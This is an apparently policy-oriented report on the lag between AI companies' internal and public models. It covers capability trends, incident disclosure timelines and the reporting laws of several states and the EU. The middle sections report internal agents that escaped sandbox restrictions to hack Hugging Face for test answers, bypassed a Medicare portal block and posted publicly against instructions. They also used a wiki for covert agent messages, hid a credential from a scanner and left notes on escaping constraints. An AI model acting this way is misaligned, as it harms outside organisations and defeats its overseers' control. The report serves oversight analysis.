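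Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on AECI in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. These scores are read by eye from Anthropic's graph in *Over eight months of progress in two*, which estimates that a gain of this size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic then released Opus 4.7, which was much weaker than Mythos Preview. An outsider could reasonably conclude that the company had built one exceptional model, perhaps by making it much larger, and that its normal rate of progress had not changed. Although thezvi was always sceptical of this interpretation, he considers it valid for anyone looking only at public models.

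A trend line could not settle the question because the result depended heavily on where the line bent. With the break at Opus 4.5, Anthropic estimated that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger increase mostly reflects the jump to Mythos Preview, and one jump is weak evidence of the pace that follows.

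If this was a single jump, progress would return to its old pace and public models would gradually catch up with the exceptional one. If the trend has become steeper, each month of delay leaves outsiders about twice as many points behind as before.

Models 2, 3 and 4 are evidence for a steeper line rather than a single jump, because Anthropic's scores kept rising faster than the old trend after Mythos Preview. Adding the newest internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, to about 1.9 times. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty, so the internal models are more useful for showing that the faster growth continued.

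Capabilities may have both jumped and started growing faster. The pseudonymous dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a page of comments on LessWrong. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the scores quite well. dprkay prefers the hypothesis that the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. The error bars are wide enough to allow this and several other curves.

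Another objection concerns what caused Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out on the comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that this acceleration is visible in Epoch's ordinary index, without any internal models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on that index from any company began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. On nostalgebraist's account, the earlier acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning models later.

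Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's experience weakens this argument, because its speed-up also lasted, and AI agents at the time were too weak to have caused it. METR may have a good answer, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted its reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. The dispute matters greatly for forecasts, because an acceleration that feeds on itself could keep growing. It matters less for measuring the present gap, because both sides accept that Anthropic's models have been improving faster.

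### The gap in points and months

Brinton, who wants companies to do their research only with released models, estimates the average gap from METR's chart. He averages the daily difference between Anthropic's internal and public capabilities from late February, when the early Mythos Preview reached most of the company's staff, to late September, when Model 4 appears. This gives about 5 AECI points. The estimate rises to 5.4 if he accounts for the period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable, a public model, and falls to 4.5 in another variant of the calculation.

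An analyst can convert this gap into months by dividing it by the number of points that models gain each month. dprkay puts the recent rate at about 29 AECI points a year, or 2.4 a month, so a 5-point gap equals about two months of progress. At the old rate of 15.5 points a year, the same gap would have equaled almost four months. The recent rate is better for estimating how soon public models will catch up, provided that they are also improving at that rate.

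Converting a gap in AECI points into time requires AECI's own slope, the number of points it rises per year. Using the slope of Epoch's index could give the wrong answer, because a point on that index need not represent the same improvement as a point on AECI.

Brinton calculated his estimate in a short forum post, so it deserves less weight than METR's findings. The period he covers begins when an exceptionally strong model reached the staff, and may not be typical. The chart dates models by when most employees could use them, which hides any head start that a small research team had. It also covers only Anthropic, and the best public model on a given day may have come from another company. In that case, the gap between internal and public AI was smaller than the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models.

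The gap also varies around its average. It widens when staff get a new model and narrows when the company releases one. When Mythos Preview was announced, it scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6, or more than three months of progress at the recent rate. But dprkay finds that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. An official who assumed a constant two-month gap would have underestimated it in April and overestimated it on those later dates.

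### How much a lag conceals

Some abilities grow exponentially, and for these it is more natural to ask how many times greater the ability is in internal models than in public ones. One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person.

Suppose an ability doubles every D months and a company releases each model L months after its staff start using it. The best internal model then has 2^(L/D) times the ability of the model the company is now releasing. Outsiders can see only the released model's ability, so they underestimate the current level by that factor.

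| Release lag (L) | Factor if ability doubles every 4 months | Factor if ability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 |

If the best public model can complete ten-hour tasks and lags the best internal model by three months, the internal model can complete tasks of about 17 hours when task length doubles every four months, and about 28 hours when it doubles every two. Halving the doubling time squares the ratio of internal to public task length. Outsiders can therefore fall further behind even if a company releases its models as promptly as before.

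This could already be happening at Anthropic. A straight line on AECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, as dprkay notes, so a line twice as steep would halve the doubling time. The table's two columns would then show the company before and after it accelerated.

The formula assumes that progress is smooth, although models arrive in steps, and that the company releases the same model its staff used. It also ignores how much computing power each side can use. The analyst Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, loosely suggests that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. If that is about right, the difference between what staff and the public can achieve with the models could be much larger than the table implies.

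Others think such calculations exaggerate the gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. The length of task that models could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolation from METR's chart would suggest. If an ability in real work doubled only once a year, a three-month lag would put internal models ahead by a factor of about 1.2, which few officials would need to worry about.

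Naam's argument is strongest for OpenAI, where he has the best data. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable detail, so his findings do not rule out a faster pace there. On the public side of the comparison, METR's own researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Without a reliable doubling time, the formula is more useful for testing whether a decision would change than for producing a single estimate.

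### Does competition keep the gap short?

Competition should put some limit on the lag, because a company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to a rival that releases a similar one. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. The gap averages two months of progress and sometimes shrinks to three weeks, and it would probably be larger if the company were holding back its best work.

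However, a company can keep its customers by releasing a model that is better than its rivals' but not its own best. The internal models that share dates with public ones may be an example. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying model. If so, Anthropic released one version while its staff had a slightly stronger one. Customers would have had no reason to leave, because they could not buy the stronger version anywhere.

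Competition also did not force OpenAI to release its mathematics model between May and July, when the company had safety concerns. A company with a large lead would face even less pressure. It could satisfy the market with its second-best model and use the best one to extend its lead, so the gap could grow just when outsiders most needed to know about it. Testing the competition argument would require comparing the dates of internal use and public release for many models at several companies, to see whether lags shortened after a rival's release. The six-week lag for Mythos Preview and a few minimum figures for OpenAI are not enough data for this test.

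Anthropic's figures are also a poor guide to other companies' models. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI accelerated in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, so using one company's slope to convert a lead in points into months could give the wrong number for the other. The dates of OpenAI's mathematical results give minimum lags between its internal and public models, but they don't show how many points ahead the internal models were.

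METR's *Progress Report* (2026) establishes that evaluators had access to Google's and Meta's most capable internal models in the first half of the year. That access doesn't show how long employees had been using the models or by how much they outscored the public ones. The leak of access to 52 internal xAI models also came without dates of first use or comparable scores. Neither METR's November study nor Brinton's calculation measures the gap at any Chinese developer. Lags might be shorter in China, because a company that is behind its rivals has more reason to release quickly, but this is a guess from incentives. An official who needs a figure for any of these companies could test whether the decision changes across a range of lags, from the six weeks of Mythos Preview to the six months of GPT-4.

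## How did hazards from internal models become known in 2026?

Several internal models did something dangerous in 2026. Measurements of the gap don't show this, because they only cover how capable the models are. When people found out is a rough test of how well outsiders can detect such hazards. In four of the five cases below, the public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it began. By comparison, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after most of its staff got access to it. A company could therefore use a model internally, have an incident and release the model before anyone outside heard about the incident.

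| Incident | Began | Company knew | Government told | Public learned | Days until public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by the victim | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 (attack); 10 (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 |
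| OpenAI's long-running model posts on GitHub | By about 11 May | Soon afterwards | Not stated | 20 July | At least 70 |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | 24 May | Probably by 21 June | Date not disclosed | By 5 September | About 104 |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April | Not stated | Not stated | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get it, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

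Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI that sorts through its security data. It reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then its staff had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. They wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An official who read the notice that day would reasonably have worried about criminals using models that were already available, rather than about tests inside an AI company.

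At first, OpenAI didn't know that it was the attacker either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's security team to investigate the company's own agents, and it found Hugging Face credentials that they had used. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI then realised that it was the attacker. It disclosed this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

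Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier internal signs. On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents on an internal server. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed such messages along with forbidden internet access. But the people who handled a security incident on the same server on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were.

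The team's observation in late May, about six weeks before the attack, was a weak signal in Ansoff's sense. Only OpenAI's staff could have followed it up. Outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI's account of those weeks because the company asked the independent investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case did much less damage but took far longer to come out. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicines. An Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, blocked its access to some data, and the agent got around the block. It obtained non-public statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The model was unreleased, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite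 at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

OpenAI told the government about the breach by email on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, counting in Australian dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the breach in the early morning of 19 June in Australia. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is the date The Straits Times gives.

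The public waited another two weeks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported. The total of 97 days has three parts:

- **54 days for OpenAI to find the breach.** Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives the date of detection as 11 August, and the tabled documents confirm that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August in Australia.
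- **29 days for OpenAI to tell the government.** Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first.
- **14 days for the government to tell the public.** The documents show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

Better detection could have shortened only the first part. For the remaining 43 days, somebody knew about the breach but had not passed the information on.

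Some of that delay happened inside the government. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff did not open the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute's specialists, who were among the people best able to judge what the incident meant for AI, heard about it three months after it happened.

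Outsiders know these dates largely because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. The government published the recommendations of its review but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

### Traces that outsiders saw but did not understand

Internal models also left public evidence months before anyone explained it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same one that was in the news for its mathematics in May. In one internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to a company chat channel, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

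OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several people working on the same benchmark had already seen it. They used the method, and at least six later record-breaking entries cited the post. These people presumably took it for an ordinary contribution, since they had no reason to recognise it as direct evidence of an internal model disobeying its instructions.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and other incidents. It then built new tests and a system that monitors whole working sessions instead of single actions, and restored limited access. The company described all this on 20 July, at least ten weeks after the GitHub post, according to Transformer.

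In the German case, OpenAI's agents used a wiki as a message board. The technology news site SiliconANGLE dates their first successful edit to 24 May. A moderator noticed the edits in June and began deleting them. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site as a person would, and the edits stopped the next day. Someone at OpenAI probably knew about the edits by then, although the visits do not prove it.

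OpenAI acknowledged the behaviour on 5 September, after a press report described it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company said it had historically treated misbehaviour by its models as a research question, to be discussed in publications such as the system cards that developers issue with new models. This works poorly for internal models, because a model that is never released may never get a system card.

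The first wiki edit came seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The behaviour was similar in both cases, with agents leaving each other messages in places nobody had set aside for that purpose. If an outside scanner had heard about the wiki in June and traced the edits to OpenAI, officials would have had a few weeks' warning that the company's agents were acting on other people's websites. The moderator had noticed the hazard but probably could not tell what it was or who was responsible.

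### How the discoveries compare

| Incident | Who noticed first | How the public learned | What the model was doing | Was the model unreleased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | Notices from the victim and OpenAI | A cybersecurity test | Mainly |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a search of its records | The prime minister | Training or testing | Yes |
| GitHub post | OpenAI recognised it; benchmark users also saw it | OpenAI's voluntary post | A test of AI research ability | Yes |
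| German wiki | A moderator | Reuters | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's breaches | Not stated | Anthropic's announcement | Cybersecurity tests | In part |

The fastest warning came from a victim with excellent security. Hugging Face, an AI company that uses AI to monitor its systems, told the public within five days. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing for 83 days, even though its security centre operates around the clock. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Most organisations' security is probably closer to Services Australia's than to Hugging Face's.

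A company that searches its own records can find incidents that no victim has noticed. In October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Nobody outside the company could have done this review, because only OpenAI had the records.

Such a search finds incidents long after they happen. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. As a result, he said, the company reported a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case, and the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

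The discoveries were also connected, so the year's cases do not count as independent successes for detection. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The attack also led Anthropic to search hundreds of millions of transcripts. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI's own alert on 19 July might still have prompted a review, but the public would have relied on OpenAI to announce what it found.

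Reuters' report on the wiki shows that journalists can reveal cases a company has not announced. OpenAI had classified this one as research, and no general US law required the company to announce it, so outside pressure mattered. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but Fortune (2026) reports that it would not say when, so regulators may have known before the public did. The Reuters report came about eleven weeks after OpenAI's staff had apparently visited the site.

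OpenAI's voluntary post is the most informative source on what internal models do when no outsider is affected. It describes two behaviours that no victim or moderator could have reported: the model tried and failed, without a good reason, to get into other employees' computing environments, and it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

But OpenAI chose when to publish. It had celebrated the model's mathematical work two months earlier without mentioning any misbehaviour. OpenAI also wrote in the post that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the model. This referred to one model under new safeguards, but a reader could easily have taken it as reassurance about OpenAI's internal models in general. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack the day after the post.

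### Testing and ordinary use

Most of these incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, not while employees were using them for everyday work. CNA reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the misconfigured tests date back to April and names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment requires a system to be doing work the company values, so under that definition these incidents count as part of development.

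In a cybersecurity test, the company asks a model to attack something and often removes the safeguards that would make it refuse. OpenAI had done both before the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the problems that agents discussed on their message board during the attack were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so the agents also had a strong reason to cheat. An official who counted break-ins under these conditions would get a poor estimate of how often they happen when an employee asks for help with a spreadsheet.

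The Medicare incident was less damaging, but it is better evidence about everyday use because of the task involved. Although it also occurred in training or testing, the agent was asked to look up figures on medical spending, as an office worker might ask, and nobody had asked it to attack anything.

Only OpenAI's long-running model provides direct evidence from ordinary internal use, although the GitHub post came from an evaluation. The company reports that employees' limited use of the model revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. After adding safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. OpenAI did not say how many sessions employees had run, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the model misbehaved.

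### The hazards that stayed inside

All five incidents reached something outside the company that built the model, such as a server, a government portal or a public web page, which is largely why outsiders know about them. Hazards that stay inside a company are much less likely to become known. Because of this selection effect, the five incidents do not show that hazards from internal models usually reach the outside.

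The public record can be a misleading guide to how many incidents stay inside companies. Suppose, hypothetically, that it contains ten incidents that affected outsiders and one that stayed inside a company. If outsiders eventually hear about half of each kind, there were about 20 incidents that affected outsiders and two that stayed inside. But if they hear about only one in fifty of the incidents that stay inside, there were about 50 of those. Outsiders can't tell from the record which is the case, because they have no way to measure what share of internal incidents becomes public.

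All of the year's cases also involve unauthorised actions by a model. Other hazards that can arise before release, such as theft and misuse by staff, may not have occurred, or they may have left no trace on computers outside the developer.

Even some unauthorised actions would be very hard to detect. Transformer gives the example of a model that quietly alters numbers or hides inconvenient results in a company's research. It also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. That hazard seems to have stayed inside OpenAI, which shows that hazards contained within a company can still become public. But it took a journalist to reveal it, since no victim would have come forward.

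Outsiders also lack a full picture of the incidents that affected other organisations. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a small number of accounts on other services. By early October, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. The two figures do not measure exactly the same thing. The public knows the names of only a few of the notified organisations.

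The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard companies look. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, so it would miss anything earlier. A rise in reported incidents next year could mean that models are behaving worse or that companies are searching more thoroughly. A report of no incidents is also ambiguous unless the company describes its search. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no breaches of government websites there, and this was some evidence of their absence because the company also said how many transcripts it had checked.

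## What must companies report about internal use?

Most of what the public learned about the 2026 incidents came from victims, journalists or companies that chose to publish. By December 2026, three American states had passed laws that require developers to report on their internal use of AI, and European Union rules may require this too. But the state reports are confidential, and hardly any of the year's known incidents clearly meet the state laws' definition of a reportable incident.

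### California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the first of the three, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Because the threshold is based on training, the law applies to a developer before anyone outside has used its model.

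Only "large" frontier developers must report regularly on internal use, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd test here because a company that keeps all its models internal doesn't sell access to them. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans only one product, could train a model far above the compute threshold without having to report on it regularly to the state.

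A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it chooses "another reasonable schedule" and notifies the office in writing. It must also publish a transparency report, including the results of risk assessments, but only when it makes a model available to third parties.

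The definition of "catastrophic risk" limits what these summaries contain. The term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. The list does not include rapid acceleration of AI research or concentration of power. A company whose internal models had doubled its pace of research would have to mention this in a summary only if it thought the change made one of the listed outcomes more likely.

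Incident reporting applies to every frontier developer, large or not. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The form asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Four kinds of event qualify:

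- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

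Only deception can count as a reportable incident before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government copied the weights of a company's best internal model, the company would have no incident to report unless someone was injured.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended on whether the agents deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The breach of the Medicare portal is a weaker candidate for reporting. The strongest is probably the case of OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. The company itself first judges whether it must report each incident. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so outsiders will not learn what OpenAI decided unless the company or an official tells them.

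According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants an amendment requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. The proposal concerns monitoring rather than reporting, but it matters for reporting because companies can only report incidents they notice.

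Members of the public can also report incidents, so outside scanners have somewhere to send a warning. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Before 1 January 2027, the law does not require the state to publish even the number of reports it has received. From that date, the office must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The annual report does not have to include the summaries of internal-use risk.

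The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large developer. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would still break the law but wouldn't face this penalty. The maximum penalty would have covered the cost of about two days of OpenAI's search through its own records in October.

### New York and Illinois

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements its law to matter well beyond the state. New York and Illinois have already copied the law's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, so companies there also don't have to report a theft of model weights that injures nobody.

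New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments also define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This spares companies from following two definitions, but New York's law now leaves out the same companies as California's, those with powerful models and few customers.

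New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in several respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. They need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. That office can share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's equivalent clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

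The most useful difference may be the office's power to make rules. The office can consider new reporting or publication requirements without waiting for the legislature, such as asking developers to give notice whenever a new model goes into internal use. But the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model trained in Texas and used only in San Francisco might fall outside it.

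Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same maximum penalties as New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act requires developers to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the agency summaries of internal-use risk every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts. From 2028 they must pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance and publish a redacted copy, which neither of the other states requires.

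AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three laws. None of the three contains a general duty to warn the victim. OpenAI had found the Medicare breach by 12 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, the deadline for reporting it would have been 27 August in California and, had New York's law been in force, 15 August in New York. Either report would have gone to a US state office, so the Australian government would have heard sooner only if that office had passed the news on.

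### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this group once its training has used 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A Code of Practice, approved in 2025, sets out how the companies that sign it can comply.

Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which Kwon and Casper read as including development before a model reaches the market. They must also report serious incidents, even if the model involved never reaches the public. The first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for less urgent harms. A theft of weights would probably count as a cybersecurity breach, so the Code covers a hazard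 that the state laws mostly miss. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All of this depends on whether the Act applies to a model that its developer never sells in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act's scope. The attack on Hugging Face prompted her to address the question.

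The Act can be read to cover most internal models that are in use, although Article 2 applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the market, which seems to exclude internal ones. The Act treats AI systems differently from the models inside them, and a company can put a system "into service" by supplying it for its own use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Kwon and Casper point out that internal use usually requires this kind of integration, since staff connect the model to tools, code and company infrastructure.

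The same recital exempts a provider's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for its research assistant, but a regulator could answer that a model that writes most of the code for the company's next product is essential to that product. The regulator's argument seems stronger for models that do a large share of the research than for an experimental model that a few staff are trying out. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding as articles are, and Kwon and Casper describe the boundaries as untested.

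A second possible exemption in the Act covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think it applies, for example, to a deliberately flawed model built for safety experiments, but not to a model that speeds up commercial development.

The case for coverage is also much stronger if employees use the system in an EU office than if they are all in California. A developer that intends to sell the model in the EU later has a weaker argument against coverage, because the Code's duties begin before release.

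Even if the Act applies, the Commission may learn little about what an internal model can do. According to Kwon and Casper, companies must submit detailed reports with test results when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which the Code defines as a high-level description. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues interpret the Code more broadly in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They read it, like the California and New York laws, as requiring risk reports on internal use, and they offer companies a single format for all three. Companies that adopted this format would give European officials more information than Kwon and Casper's reading requires.

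| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Yes |
| Who reports regularly on internal use | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk; coverage of purely internal models is in dispute |
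| Regular report | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts | Safety framework; detailed report when the model reaches the market |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| First annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | None comparable |
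| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Federal law and the stock market

The United States has no federal law aimed specifically at companies that develop highly capable AI. CNA reported in September 2026 that developers had no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new abilities that had not yet caused concrete harm.

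President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training activities, the protection of their model weights and the results of adversarial safety tests. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the states later adopted the same threshold. The duties began during development, so a company could not avoid them by keeping a model internal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, eight months before California passed SB 53.

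Several bills would restore some of this. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions against harm. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Department of Energy access to models on request. A federal law could also displace state duties. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and all three states can let developers satisfy their incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required independent audits.

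Securities law has become more relevant since Anthropic's stock market debut in November. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. This rule adds the most to other reporting requirements in cases of theft. If someone stole the weights of Anthropic's best unreleased model, investors would almost certainly want to know, and the company would have to disclose the theft publicly even if no state law required a report. Because the deadline depends on when the company decides the theft is material, disclosure could come more than four business days after the company discovers it.

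The rule is a poor source of warnings about the model itself because it exists to protect investors, whose interests may differ from the public's. If one of Anthropic's models broke into a small hospital's systems, the break-in might do the hospital serious damage but cost Anthropic too little to be material. A dangerous ability that appears in a test is not a cybersecurity incident, and it might even make the company more valuable.

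Other federal and state rules apply only after something goes wrong. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its systems are, and the Justice Department could use ordinary fraud and computer crime laws. None of these rules gives officials regular information about internal models.

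### What counts as internal use

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified unclear scope as a gap in every regime they examined. Under the state laws, a large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the length of time or how far the company relies on the results. Illinois passed its law six months after Kwon and Casper's criticism and repeated the phrase without defining it. Most of Anthropic's employees could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks, which the company could have called either extensive use or a late stage of testing.

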